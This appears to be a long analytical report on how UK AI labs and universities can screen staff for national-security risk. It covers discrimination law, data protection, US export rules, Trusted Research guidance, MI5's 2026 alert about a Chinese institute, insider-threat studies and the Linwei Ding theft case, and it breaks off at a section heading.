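Section 192 of the *Equality Act 2010* permits, "for the purpose of safeguarding national security, anything it is proportionate to do". Both government and private employers can rely on it. The official note, *Section 192*, gives the example of denying people of one nationality access to sensitive information, which is lawful if it is a proportionate way to guard against terrorist attacks.

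An AI lab would have to show that its purpose was national security. If it only feared that a competitor would copy its product, the purpose would be commercial. It would have a better case if a hostile state could use its model in cyber attacks, but it would still need evidence that excluding or restricting people of a particular nationality was proportionate.

Babcock Integrated Technology, a defence contractor, relied on this defence and lost. According to the Employment Tribunals' *Mr N Narli v Babcock Integrated Technology Ltd* (2024), Narli was a mechanical engineer with British and Turkish nationality who started agency work on the Dreadnought nuclear submarine on 8 August 2022. He had declared both nationalities during his BPSS checks. On his first day, a manager said that Rolls-Royce had once dismissed him, a claim he denies. Colleagues looked at his CV, noticed that he had studied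 in Turkey and asked the security team about his nationality. Babcock ended the engagement three days after he started, and accepted that his dual nationality was at least part of the reason.

The contract barred anyone who was "not a UK National" from certain material. Babcock read this as excluding dual nationals, but the tribunal found that it did not exclude them. Babcock's security director accepted that the meaning of such terms varied between contracts. Asking the customer to clarify this one would have taken two or three weeks, and he believed Babcock had not asked because it needed the work done immediately.

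The tribunal also did not accept that dual nationals are obviously a greater risk. On Babcock's reading, someone with British and Russian nationality could have qualified by giving up the Russian one just before starting. Babcock offered no evidence for the greater risk, and had taken on two foreign nationals for the contract, with permission.

In *Mr Neva Narli v Babcock Integrated Technology Ltd* (2024), the employment tribunal upheld Narli's claim and ruled out the exceptions in section 192, Schedule 9 and Schedule 23. Babcock had argued that he could not have stayed in the job without Security Check (SC) clearance. The tribunal found a 40% chance that he would have lost it for lawful reasons two weeks later.

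A tribunal ruled that Binary AI, a company with links to defence organisations, did not racially discriminate against Tianlin Xu, a Chinese scientist who applied for a lead role (McCulloch, 2025, *AI company did not racially discriminate against Chinese candidate, rules tribunal*). The founder sent her encouraging emails but eventually chose someone else. McCulloch takes the ruling to mean that employers may refuse sensitive national security jobs to Chinese nationals and to candidates from Russia, North Korea and Iran.

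The formal judgment, the Employment Tribunals' *Ms T Xu v Binary.ai Ltd and James Patrick-Evans* (2025), rejects her claims of direct and indirect discrimination in a single sentence that does not mention section 192. The result alone doesn't show that Binary AI won on national security grounds, because a direct claim can also fail if the employer had another reason for its choice, and an indirect claim can fail if the rule was proportionate. Decisions at this level also don't bind other tribunals, so a lab should have a lawyer read the full reasons before it relies on the case.

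Employment Cases Update's summary of *Jamaluddin v British Airways PLC & Ors* (2012) records that a tribunal dismissed the claims of an employee who was kept from working because of security fears, but does not give the legal grounds for the decision.

This report therefore has no confirmed example of a private employer winning on section 192. One may well exist, since the government's online collection of tribunal decisions goes back only to 2017 and many disputes settle before a hearing.

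Government employers have used the section 192 exception in ways that private employers would find difficult. In *Mr V Patel v Home Office*, an Employment Tribunal case, the Home Office had withdrawn a posting in New Delhi from a British officer with SC clearance because he had so many relatives in India. It relied on section 192 in case the tribunal found direct race discrimination. Any employer that asks about family abroad could face a similar claim based on national origins.

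The government can also defend itself with secret evidence. In *Home Office v Tariq*, a Supreme Court case, Lord Mance describes a closed procedure that excludes the claimant and his lawyers from parts of the hearing. A special advocate represents the claimant in those parts, but the claimant cannot freely consult the advocate about the secret material. In *Home Office v Shah*, a 2025 appeal, the judge held that a tribunal had wrongly ruled that an immigration officer should receive a proposed summary of the Home Office's defence. A private lab would rarely have intelligence of this kind. In the Babcock case, the parties agreed that no closed hearing was necessary.

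### Three screening policies

Suppose a lab wants extra checks on people who can copy its model weights. It could decide whom to check by their nationality, where they have lived or their job.

A policy of extra checks for Chinese nationals is direct discrimination if the checks put them at a disadvantage, for example by delaying their start or requiring an additional interview. To defend the policy, the lab would need to rely on section 192 or a government requirement. It would also struggle to show that the policy was proportionate, because the checks would cover every Chinese engineer with no link to Chinese intelligence and miss a British engineer who worked for it.

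The second policy applies to anyone who has recently lived in a listed country. On its face it is not direct discrimination, because it treats a British citizen returning from Shanghai the same as a Chinese citizen arriving from there. But it affects Chinese citizens far more often, so the lab would have to justify it as proportionate. That would be fairly easy if the extra check were a police certificate for the years abroad, which British records do not cover, and much harder if it were an interview about loyalty. The lab should record why each country is on the list, and managers must not waive the checks only for British returners.

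The BPSS rule on six months abroad is safer than a list of specific countries because it covers every country. Schedule 23 to the Equality Act 2010 would protect a residence rule only if the government had required or approved it.

Extra checks for every holder of a sensitive post carry the least legal risk, but they can still discriminate indirectly. Migrants may find it harder to produce ten years of references, for example, so the lab should accept other reliable evidence. The policy costs more, because a lab with 200 such posts has to check 200 people, but it catches risks that the other two miss, such as a British researcher who has never lived abroad but receives money from a foreign company.

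The Trusted Research Evaluation Framework (TREF), the self-assessment tool that NPSA and NCSC publish for universities, advises them to make additional provisions for people from "high-risk" jurisdictions. A university that takes "from" to mean citizenship or birth is adopting the first policy, and one that takes it to mean recent residence is adopting the second. Because TREF is voluntary, a university would probably find it hard to argue that a minister required the discrimination. It could follow the advice more safely by asking everyone in a sensitive post about foreign employers, funding and obligations, and adding safeguards where the answers justify them.

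ATAS is different because the government itself selects people by nationality. A university that refuses to let someone start without a required certificate can probably rely on Schedule 23. Schedule 23 wouldn't cover extra checks that the university chose to run on the same nationalities.

Employers can also reduce the risk by not asking for nationality until they need it, which for most is at the right-to-work check. NPSA suggests moving the date of birth from the main application form to a separate monitoring form, in case of age discrimination claims, and the same precaution makes sense for nationality.

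### Data protection and criminal records

Screening files contain personal data, so employers must also comply with the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) and the Data Protection Act 2018, both amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Employers need a lawful basis for each check, must tell candidates what they collect and why, and may collect only what is necessary.

Consent is usually a poor legal basis for screening, because a candidate who wants the job can't freely refuse. Most private employers rely on legitimate interests instead. The employer must identify a real purpose, show that the check is necessary for it, and weigh that purpose against the candidate's interests. A credit report might pass this test for someone who controls the company's bank accounts, but not for a receptionist.

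Since February 2026, employers relying on certain "recognised" legitimate interests, which include safeguarding national security, have not had to weigh them against the individual's interests. A lab might use this basis to check whether an applicant for a post with access to dangerous technology has foreign state funding. It would still have to show that the check was necessary, and the change does not affect the Equality Act.

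Criminal record data has extra protection. Besides a lawful basis, the employer needs to meet one of the conditions in Schedule 1 to the Data Protection Act 2018, several of which require a written policy on how it handles and deletes the data. The employer should normally ask for a criminal record only after making a provisional offer, so that it doesn't collect records on everyone it interviews. The rules on spent convictions also apply.

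An employer must not get around those rules by making a candidate request their own police data and hand it over. NPSA's 2023 guide cites the offence under section 56 of the old 1998 Act and gives a minimum fine of £10,000, but the current offence is in section 184 of the 2018 Act. In England and Wales the fine is unlimited, with no £10,000 minimum. The offence covers existing staff and contractors as well as recruits, and an employer can't argue in its defence that the record would help to prevent crime.

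### Searching the internet

Employers are most likely to collect too much information when they search for a candidate online. Social media accounts may reveal a candidate's religion, health, politics or ethnic origin, which data protection law gives extra protection. Once a recruiter has seen this information, it is also hard for the employer to prove that it didn't affect the decision.

NPSA's *Use of the internet in pre-employment screening* (2015) recommends that employers first decide which posts need an internet search, and that they warn applicants early. It says employers should look only at public information, and shouldn't ask for passwords or send friend requests to see private posts. They should take a single "snapshot" instead of following someone's accounts for weeks. It also recommends searching for every applicant in the same way. A recruiter who searched only for candidates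 with Chinese names would risk a discrimination claim.

The guidance still cites the 1998 Act, but most of its advice is still sound. The search should have a specific purpose, such as finding undisclosed jobs or conflicts of interest. Ideally, someone other than the hiring manager would do the search and pass on only what is relevant.

Online search results can easily be wrong. NPSA advises employers to make sure that a page belongs to the applicant and not to someone with the same name. This confusion is common with Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet. Someone with almost no online presence may have good reasons for it. NPSA's 2023 guide advises employers to let candidates discuss the findings and not to base a decision on the search results alone.

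Some screening companies use software to score candidates. The 2025 Act relaxed the restrictions on significant decisions made without human involvement, but employers must still tell the person about the decision, let them challenge it and provide human review if they ask. The rules remain stricter when the software uses sensitive data such as ethnic origin or political opinions.

### How long to keep the file

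Data protection law sets no general period for keeping screening records, but employers must not keep them longer than necessary. The seven-year retention period in BS 7858 is not a legal requirement, so an employer that follows it should be able to explain why. The employer can often delete the criminal record certificate early and keep only a note saying that it saw the certificate and what it decided.

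An employer may need to defend a decision later, so deleting everything immediately would be unwise. Narli lost his post in August 2022 and brought his claim in January 2023, after the three-month limit, but the tribunal let the case proceed. An employer that had already destroyed the record of its reasons would have struggled to defend itself.

Candidates can also ask for copies of their own data. Some information is exempt, including confidential references, but recruiters should assume that the candidate may read their notes. Since June 2026, employers have had to provide a way to complain about their use of personal data and acknowledge complaints within 30 days.

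### Hiring in Britain and the United States

A lab that recruits in London and San Francisco cannot use one policy for both. The main differences under federal law are:

| Issue | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | Protected as part of race | Immigration law protects US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents, but not most people on work visas |
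| National origin | Protected as part of race | Protected under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act at employers with 15 or more staff, and under immigration law at those with 4 to 14 |
| Security exception | Any employer, if proportionate | Mainly posts under a government security programme, or where a law or government contract requires citizenship |
| Report from a screening company | Lawful basis and notice to the candidate | Separate written notice and the candidate's written permission |
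| Sharing controlled technology with foreign staff in the country | Usually no export licence | May need a licence, depending on citizenship or permanent residence |

American law gives less protection to foreigners on work visas, but they still have some rights. A lab that rejected an Indian engineer on a work visa might not break the citizenship rule, but he could claim national-origin discrimination under Title VII if the lab accepted Canadians on the same visa.

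The US Fair Credit Reporting Act requires an employer to get a candidate's consent before buying a background report from an outside company, but not before its own staff telephone a referee. Before rejecting someone because of a report, the employer must give them a copy and a summary of their rights. Britain has no exact equivalent of this step. The Act sets no time limit on reporting convictions, although some states do. A lab's American office could therefore receive a report of a conviction that its London office would have to disregard as spent.

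The two countries differ most on export control. Under the main US regulations, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. US permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum are exempt. Employers must also state on the application for several types of work visa whether the person will need an export licence.

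An American lab therefore has a lawful reason to ask about citizenship, but only for people who will handle controlled technology. It should not limit that work to "US citizens only", because the exemption from the licence requirement also covers many non-citizens whom immigration law protects from citizenship discrimination.

UK export law has no general equivalent. Whether a licence is needed depends mostly on whether the technology leaves the country. A Chinese engineer can usually read controlled source code in London without a licence, but a British colleague may need one to open the same file on a trip to Dubai. The main exception is technology for weapons of mass destruction.

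US rules can still apply in the London office because they cover American technology abroad. Showing that technology to an Iranian engineer there may require a US licence. If the lab moved her off the project because of her nationality, it could face a claim for direct discrimination in Britain. Schedule 23 would not give it a defence, because it covers British legislation and ministers, not American regulations.

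Defence contractors can reduce this conflict by requiring SC clearance. Babcock normally required it from anyone with unescorted access to its production building, whatever project they worked on, because some of its other contracts came under the US arms regulations. A lab without a government customer can't sponsor that clearance, so it would have to obtain the US licence, keep the technology out of the London office, or take legal advice on whether it could defend restricting her access.

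## Using Trusted Research to assess foreign ties

Even if every reference and police certificate was clean, the London company would not know who had paid for Lin's doctorate or who used her results. The Trusted Research guidance from NPSA and NCSC is more useful for finding this out.

Most of the Trusted Research guidance concerns organisations, such as partner universities, sponsors and companies that want a licence. An employer can investigate these fairly freely, because their owners and funders are often on public record and nobody loses a job if one is turned down. When screening an applicant, the employer wants to know about the person's obligations to others, such as work owed in return for a second salary or a commitment to return home after a scholarship. A link to a worrying organisation is a reason to ask about it, but it is weak evidence about loyalty. Someone with a chemistry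 degree from a university that does military research may never have been involved in that research.

### Sensitive research, partners and funders

The employer starts by listing the research that a foreign state might want. NPSA and NCSC mention sensitive medical data and commercially sensitive information. The list should also include work with military uses and anything subject to export control. An employer that has done a role-based risk assessment will already have most of this list.

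Projects change direction, so the list needs regular review. For example, research on marking images to prove who owns them uses some of the same methods as steganography, which spies can use to communicate by hiding messages in ordinary files.

For each sensitive project, the employer then finds out who the partner is, who owns it and who pays for its side of the work. Mondaq's *MI5 Warning*, a law firm's advice to universities, adds two more questions: who will receive the results, and who may use them. A partner university can be perfectly genuine while the money for its project comes from somewhere else. The employer can:

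- ask the partner in writing to name every funder, including any that pays through another body
- search for each name in the original language, because English translations vary
- read the funding acknowledgements in the partner's earlier papers on the subject
- require the partner by contract to report any change of funder, and reserve the right to stop work

If the partner won't answer, the employer can still work with it on research that both sides would publish anyway, but letting it into a project on the sensitive list would be careless.

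### Outside posts and conflicts of interest

The next step is to ask staff and recruits about their own ties. For a sensitive post, a declaration form could cover:

- other jobs, visiting posts and honorary titles, paid or unpaid
- consultancy work, including informal arrangements
- grants and scholarships from abroad, and any conditions attached
- companies and patents in which the person has a stake
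- any duty to share results with a foreign body or to return to a country

The China Scholarship Council, a government body that funds many Chinese doctoral students abroad, normally requires them to return to China for two years afterwards. The scholarship is an ordinary way to pay for a doctorate, but a company planning to train someone for five years would want to know about that condition.

An employer can check part of the form against public sources. Academic papers list each author's institutions and usually name the funders, so an employer can easily find a second affiliation that the CV omits. Paid advice is much harder to trace. Tahlia Peterson of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, told Nikkei Asia that universities' due diligence often fails to record informal consultancy, according to the Argentine news site Infobae.

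Suppose one applicant held a Chinese state scholarship until 2024 and says so. Another has a current, unpaid visiting professorship at a foreign military university, in the same field as the job, and leaves it off her CV. The second case is more serious, even though she isn't paid, because the tie is current and she didn't disclose it. The employer should let her explain, since she may have thought an unpaid title didn't count. It could then ask her to give up the title, place her on a different project or withdraw the offer.

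The form should go to everyone in a sensitive post, because selecting people by nationality could breach discrimination law. It also has to be safe to fill in honestly. If the first person to declare an old foreign grant loses a promotion over it, colleagues will probably declare nothing.

### Visitors, travel and departures

Visiting researchers and secondees are still employed by their home organisation, which may keep paying them and expect a report when they return. They can also miss the screening for new staff because they don't join the payroll. The host should screen them as it would contractors, and agree written terms before they arrive. The terms should name the project, the systems the visitor can use, the owner of any results, the member of staff responsible for the visit, and the visit's end date. Without an end date, an account opened for a three-month stay could easily remain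 open for years.

Travellers need a briefing on what they may discuss, what to carry and whom to call if something goes wrong. The simplest precaution is to take a laptop that holds only the presentation, so that no other files can be lost. This also reduces the chance of breaking export law by carrying controlled technology abroad.

Staff can also be approached in these ways online, without travelling. The Straits Times' *Britain accuses China of using academics to spy on AI*, a Reuters report, cites a 2025 warning by the head of MI5 about fake job adverts designed to draw information out of British professionals. In June 2026 the security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned about Chinese spies recruiting through online job platforms. A briefing given only to travellers would miss an engineer who receives a generous offer to write a "market report"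 at home.

When someone leaves, the employer closes their accounts, recovers equipment and reminds them what they must keep confidential. For researchers, it should also check their access to shared folders, code repositories and mailing lists run by partner institutions, which its own IT department may not control. It can ask where they are going, though they may refuse to say. The same steps should apply when a visitor's secondment ends.

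### TREF's grades for recruitment

A university that uses TREF grades its own procedures as foundation, intermediate or developed. TREF covers recruitment and employment contracts, but gives recruiters little specific guidance. For people from "high-risk" jurisdictions, the university must decide which countries count and what additional provisions to make. These could range from one extra reference to a ban on entering the laboratory.

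Universities grade themselves, so two with the same grade could screen people quite differently. The grade also measures procedures rather than their results, so a university could give itself the highest grade while one of its professors drew an undeclared foreign salary.

A university that wants its employment contracts to help it manage foreign ties will therefore have to write the terms itself. The terms could require staff on sensitive projects to declare outside posts before starting, report changes within a fixed period and ask permission before accepting a foreign title or grant in the same field. Academics generally expect to be free to advise others, so a rule that covered every talk and department would cause resentment and probably fail. A rule limited to the list of sensitive research would be easier to defend.

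### What gives the advice force

No employer breaks the law merely by ignoring Trusted Research. The pressure comes from funders and from laws on particular kinds of conduct.

| Measure | What it covers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| UKRI funding conditions | Due diligence on international partners by the organisations it funds | No hold over a company without a grant |
| National Security Act 2023, section 3 | Conduct likely to materially assist a foreign intelligence service in UK-related activities | Depends on what the person knew or ought to have known |
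| National Security Act 2023, section 17 | Taking a material benefit, such as research funding, from a foreign intelligence service | Has a similar test of knowledge |
| Foreign Influence Registration Scheme | Political influence work for foreign powers, and a wider range of work for listed ones | At its launch in July 2025, the wider duty covered only Russia and Iran |
| Export controls | Transfers of controlled technology as well as goods | Most published and basic research falls outside them |
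| National Security and Investment Act 2021 | Purchases of companies and assets, which ministers can review or block | Does not cover hiring |
| National Security (State Threats) Act 2026 | Supporting, assisting or taking benefits from a designated body | Applies only once the Home Secretary has designated the body |

In 2021, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, set out the due diligence it expects from the organisations it funds when they collaborate internationally. Universities that depend on its grants effectively have to meet these expectations.

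The Foreign Influence Registration Scheme is a public register, and the work listed on it is lawful. Under the rules at its launch, nobody had to register an engineering project commissioned by a Chinese ministry unless the work involved influencing British politics.

The National Security and Investment Act covers the sale of research. In 2022 ministers used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company. The company could still have recruited the researchers who developed the technology, because the Act does not cover job offers.

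The 2026 Act became law on 8 July. The Home Office's *UK defences strengthened against foreign state-backed groups* says the Home Secretary can now designate bodies that carry out hostile activity for foreign states, including front companies and criminal gangs. According to *The National Security (State Threats) Act 2026 explained*, a guide by the law firm Gherson, prosecutors previously had to prove a link to a foreign power in each case, whereas designation establishes that link in advance.

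Solicitors Journal's *New threats to national security identified* (2026) lists the first three designated bodies: Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the Islamic Movement of Companions of the Right and Russia's GRU Volunteer Corps. Anyone who assists them or accepts payment from them faces up to 14 years in prison. Employers should be careful about applying this to past service listed on a CV. Iran conscripts men and assigns some of them to the IRGC, so an Iranian engineer may have had no choice about serving in it at 19, which is quite different from working for it now.

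None of these laws requires an employer to ask a job applicant about foreign ties, but they make it riskier not to know about them, particularly when a recruit brings an existing project or grant.

### Government advice and the new reporting route

The government set up the Research Collaboration Advice Team (RCAT) in 2021 to advise research institutions on specific collaborations. Using it is voluntary. Infobae reports that by March 2026 it had worked with more than 155 institutions and advised on more than 500 cases. A university could ask RCAT about a proposed partner in Shanghai. Using the team to vet job applicants would be less sensible, because its job is to advise on collaborations and the university would still have to make and defend its own hiring decision.

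In February 2026, ministers also arranged for the heads of MI5 and the NCSC, Sir Ken McCallum and Richard Horne, to brief leaders from more than 70 universities, according to the Department for Education's *Intelligence agencies provide briefings on foreign interference* (2026). It was the second such event and the largest so far. McCallum described how foreign states use professional networking sites and offers of money to cultivate staff and students.

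The main subject was interference, meaning attempts to shape or censor research and teaching, as distinct from theft. For example, a student whose family in China receives threats over her seminar paper is a victim of interference even if nobody wants her data.

At the same time, the government announced a £3 million package that includes the Academic Interference Reporting Route, through which senior university leaders can report concerns directly to the government and the security services. Besides speeding up individual cases, the route should help officials see when the same person or body approaches several universities. A junior researcher still has to persuade someone senior to report a concern, which could be awkward if it is about a professor who brings in a lot of money.

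### MI5's alert of 30 September 2026

On 30 September 2026 MI5 published an espionage alert about the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI). Reuters reported that it was the first alert MI5 had independently made public. MI5 said the institute has "very strong ties" to the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence service, and exists mainly "to fund academic research that directly improves MSS technical capability for espionage".

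MI5 had identified more than 100 UK-linked academics who contributed to projects that the institute funded, on subjects including AI, cybersecurity, covert communications and steganography. The Mondaq article says they all contributed "unwittingly", which goes further than MI5 did. Kingsley Napley's *MI5 Espionage Alert* (2026), another law firm's guide, says more carefully that some academics may not have known that the institute was the ultimate funder. Others may have known its name but not its links to the MSS, which MI5 described as "obfuscated".

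LondonLovesBusiness' *British spies warns academics after Chinese intelligence plot uncovered* quotes MI5's advice to review any current or planned work with the institute immediately and to establish the ultimate source of funding in any collaboration with a Chinese institution. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, went further and wrote to university heads to make sure they helped staff "end all arrangements" with the institute, according to AP's *UK tells academics to cut ties with Chinese institute*.

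China's embassy rejected the accusation as "imaginary and purely fabricated" (Stan, 2026). An embassy spokesperson said China had lodged "solemn representations" with Britain and urged its intelligence agencies to stop undermining research cooperation, according to Hindustan Times' *UK spy agency MI5 accuses Chinese institution of espionage*. Neither Reuters nor AP names any of the academics or projects, so outsiders have little to judge by beyond statements from MI5 and the embassy. But MI5 risks its credibility by making such a specific claim in public, and an employer would be unwise to wait for better proof before acting on it.

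#### Legal effect

Under section 3 of the National Security Act, a person commits an offence by acting in a way likely to materially assist a foreign intelligence service's UK-related activities, if they know or ought reasonably to know that this is likely. The maximum sentence is 14 years. By publishing the alert, MI5 made it much harder for a researcher to claim not to have known.

Kingsley Napley conclude that universities and researchers can no longer claim to be unaware of the connection. That is probably right for a university whose vice-chancellor has received a letter from the minister. It seems too strong for every individual, because the test of what someone ought to know depends partly on what else they know. A postdoctoral researcher who missed the news and never saw the funder's name might still be able to say that she neither knew nor ought to have known, but that would be much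 harder once her university had emailed her the alert.

The firm also warns that senior people can be personally liable if their institution commits an offence through their neglect. A university that never asked its staff about the institute would be in a weak position.

The outlook is less severe for earlier work. Peter Mathieson, who leads on international security for Universities UK, the vice-chancellors' association, told the Guardian that MI5 does not consider people with past links to have committed an offence, because nobody had told them the work was high-risk. continentalwire relays his account in *MI5 has made ‘I didn’t know’ harder*. This is reassuring, but it doesn't give them immunity, because MI5 doesn't decide whom to prosecute.

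#### How the universities responded

Several universities emailed staff to ask about any current or past ties to the institute, whether formal or informal, according to Infobae's account of the Nikkei Asia report. The University of Manchester said it had immediately reviewed its research links and found no formal or substantial relationship. That wording does not rule out the informal consultancy that Peterson describes. Libby Hackett, chief executive of the Russell Group of research universities, told AP that its members take national security very seriously and that international collaboration remains crucial.

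If those universities had already followed Trusted Research closely, they would have had some of the answers on file. The procedure would have marked most of the subjects as sensitive, but it could easily have failed at the next step, tracing the funder. Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026) points out that Britain has no national database of international research collaborations and that the ultimate source of an overseas partner's money is very hard to trace. A university could have asked its Chinese partner who was paying, been given the institute's name, searched for it and found nothing alarming.

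Pre-employment checks would have done even less, because working on a funded project is not a crime.

#### Using the alert in recruitment

An employer can now ask everyone who applies for a sensitive post whether they have worked on anything that this institute funded. The question should include the institute's other English name, China Academy of General Technology, and its Chinese name, 中国通用技术研究院, because a candidate may know only one of the three. A search of a candidate's papers should also cover all three names. Results for China General Technology Group, a state-owned company with a similar name, shouldn't be counted as results for the institute.

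Suppose a paper from 2023 thanks the institute for its support. The employer should ask the candidate what the project was, who arranged the money and whether the link continues. If the link ended before the alert and she explains it openly, it may just be bad luck. If it continues, she needs legal advice and the employer should not let her bring the work with her. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, the Guardian also reported that some British academics had received honours from China, including honorary titles. This is a good reason for the declaration form to ask about unpaid posts.

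### Evidence on uptake

Universities have become more active, as ARMA's survey of research organisations, RCAT's caseload and the attendance in February all suggest. Staff who handle research security also have a professional association, HERSA, which began with export controls and changed its name in early 2026 as its work widened. Digital Science, which sells research security software, is helping HERSA build a shared hub for training and guidance.

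These figures measure activity. RCAT's cases average a little over three per institution over about five years, while most British research papers have a foreign co-author. Many of those papers carry no security risk, so the number of cases could be low because universities chose them well, or because most academics never thought to ask. A count of the projects that universities changed or dropped after taking advice would be more useful.

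The evidence on foreign ties is less encouraging. Infobae cites two earlier findings. In 2021 the think tank Civitas found that more than half of the Russell Group universities had research links with manufacturers or universities connected to the Chinese military. In 2023 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee criticised some institutions for ignoring concerns and taking the money. Practice may have improved since then, but the 2026 alert shows that money from an intelligence service could still get through. Wonkhe infers from MI5's decision to go public that its usual private conversations with university leaders hadn't worked well enough.

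### Cost, vagueness and harm to collaboration

Universities complain that the government has given them a national security job without paying for it. RUSI's *Who Pays the Price for Managing China-Related Risks in UK Universities?* (2026) argues that they carry a disproportionate share of the burden, and that the government should reduce their costs and compensate them. Spread over 70 universities, the £3 million package would come to about £43,000 each, which would not pay for an experienced specialist for long. Universities gain from protecting research they hope to license, so it's fair that they pay something, but they shouldn't have to use a philosophy department's fees to investigate a foreign intelligence service.

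RUSI also calls the guidance ambiguous. Officials can reply that risks differ between projects, and that a published list of bad partners would soon go out of date and reveal to a hostile state which fronts to abandon. These objections have some merit, but the alert strongly supports the universities' case. General advice to look into funders had been available since 2019. Once MI5 gave them a name, universities could question their staff within days. More names, even if the government shared them privately, would probably help more than another guide.

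The objection about collaboration is harder to answer with evidence. According to continentalwire, British and Chinese researchers published about 150,000 papers together between 2013 and 2022, and only the United States had more joint papers with Britain. If universities begin to avoid Chinese partners because the checks are a nuisance, they will lose good research that carried no risk, and Chinese applicants may suffer too. The government doesn't want that either, and in November 2025 it announced a policy of scientific cooperation with China on climate and environment, astronomy and planetary science, health, and agriculture.

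Sam Olsen, chief analyst at the security consultancy Sibylline, thinks the greater danger is complacency. He told Nikkei Asia that nuclear fusion researchers, when asked whether they have talked to the Chinese, reply that research has no borders. Asking who funds a project barely hinders an open collaboration, so universities can address both concerns if they keep the heavier checks for sensitive work. But habitually refusing anyone whose partner or funder takes effort to look up would do real damage.

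Mondaq's *The National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026* (2026), a critical legal commentary written before the bill passed, argues that the bill's vague wording and low test of knowledge could discourage academic research. Its main example is the offence of expressing support for a designated body, which seems more likely to affect a political scientist writing about Iran than an engineer. The exceptions the Home Office describes are for diplomacy, humanitarian work, charity workers and journalists. A university should get legal advice for staff who study designated bodies.

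Peterson accepts that research security has improved but says the system developed piecemeal. The government has promised a first Research Security Strategy before the end of 2026.

### Advice for companies

A technology company can choose between two official guides with different purposes. The industry version of Trusted Research is for companies that do research with universities. It covers what the company shares, who else works in the same laboratory and who owns the results, and comes with a checklist. It would suit a drug company that sponsors a doctorate at Imperial, but would be much less useful to a software company that does all its research in-house.

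Secure Innovation, also from NPSA and NCSC, is for young technology companies and their investors. It has five headings: know the threats, secure your environment, secure your products, secure your partnerships and secure your growth. It treats hiring as one of the risks of growth, alongside expansion into new markets. It also focuses more on investors, who can learn a great deal before they invest any money. A fund that asks for source code during due diligence might obtain information that would be very hard to get by spying.

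Secure Innovation's broad advice suits a founder with 20 staff and no security manager, but it isn't a screening standard. To screen staff, the company still needs something like BS 7858 or NPSA's three levels, with a declaration of foreign ties for sensitive posts. Companies in shared offices also work close to people they have never screened. NPSA and NCSC have published separate guidance for users and providers of these spaces.

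A company that works with a university should not assume that the university has asked the same questions. The students and visitors on a joint project are not the company's employees, and some may have funding from elsewhere. The agreement can require the university to name everyone with access, disclose who funds them and tell the company before anyone new joins.

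## What pre-employment checks catch and miss

Screening examines a person's life up to the day they apply. It can expose someone who is lying about their past, and occasionally someone who already means harm. It can do little about a recruit who is honest when hired and starts copying files three years later. The value of the checks therefore depends partly on when insiders decide to misuse their access.

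### What the insider studies found

The main British evidence is the Insider Data Collection Study, which NPSA's predecessor CPNI published in 2013. According to CPNI's *Reducing Insider Risk*, the researchers analysed UK and overseas insider cases to learn how and why each happened and what could have prevented it. NPSA has since replaced the study's definition of an insider, so a new study might include somewhat different cases.

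In 76% of the cases, the insider acted on their own initiative after seeing an opportunity in the job. Only 6% were deliberate infiltration, where the person took the job in order to commit the act. NPSA quotes both figures but does not break down the other 18%. Outsiders presumably recruited many of these people after they had joined, since a CPNI (2021) note on insider risk during the pandemic lists coercion or recruitment of existing staff as a separate route.

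Taken at face value, the 6% means a perfect test of a candidate's intentions would have prevented about one case in 17. Ordinary screening might have prevented some of the others, because a person with a hidden history of fraud is probably more likely to take an opportunity.

The figure has two serious weaknesses. The researchers could study only cases that somebody had noticed, so their data would include clumsy thieves but not a trained infiltrator who copies files and leaves after two years with a good reference. Many of the employers had probably also screened their staff, so infiltrators may be scarce in the sample partly because screening kept them out. Both problems suggest that 6% understates how many people would try to get in if nobody checked.

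The study also mixed very different kinds of harm. The textbook *Mastering Risk Management* reports that unauthorised disclosure was the most common act and financial gain the main motive, each at 47% of cases. A clerk who sells customer records and an engineer who works for a foreign intelligence service both count as insiders, but an AI lab would worry much more about the engineer. The study also came out long before North Korean workers began infiltrating companies on today's scale by taking remote jobs under false identities.

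Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) shows a similar pattern in a larger American group, roughly 1,100 malicious insiders judging by its percentages. Outsiders had recruited or induced 14.0% of them, and competitors 2.4%. About 73% had no known accomplice inside or outside the organisation. This is close to the British 76%, but the two figures measure different things, because a person can join with a plan and still act alone.

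Both studies cover people who did something wrong, with no comparison group of similar employees who did not. An employer therefore can't use the studies to estimate how much a debt, a grievance or a foreign job offer raises the risk.

### Linwei Ding at Google

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, produced an unusually full public record of a theft from an AI company. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Ding moved to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and worked for several Silicon Valley companies before joining Google. He started there on 13 May 2019 and worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centres, so he had permission to see much of what he later took.

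#### What the courts decided

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The jury deliberated for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). An FBI official called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

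Judge Vince Chhabria overturned all seven of Ding's espionage convictions on 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He ruled that the evidence did not prove that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stand, so it is accurate to say that Ding stole Google's secrets while setting up a business in China, but not that he is a convicted spy.

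On 1 September the judge sentenced him to 12 months in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release. He must also repay more than $189,000, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). That report gives his fine as $25,000, but Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives it as $2,500.

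#### What he took, and when

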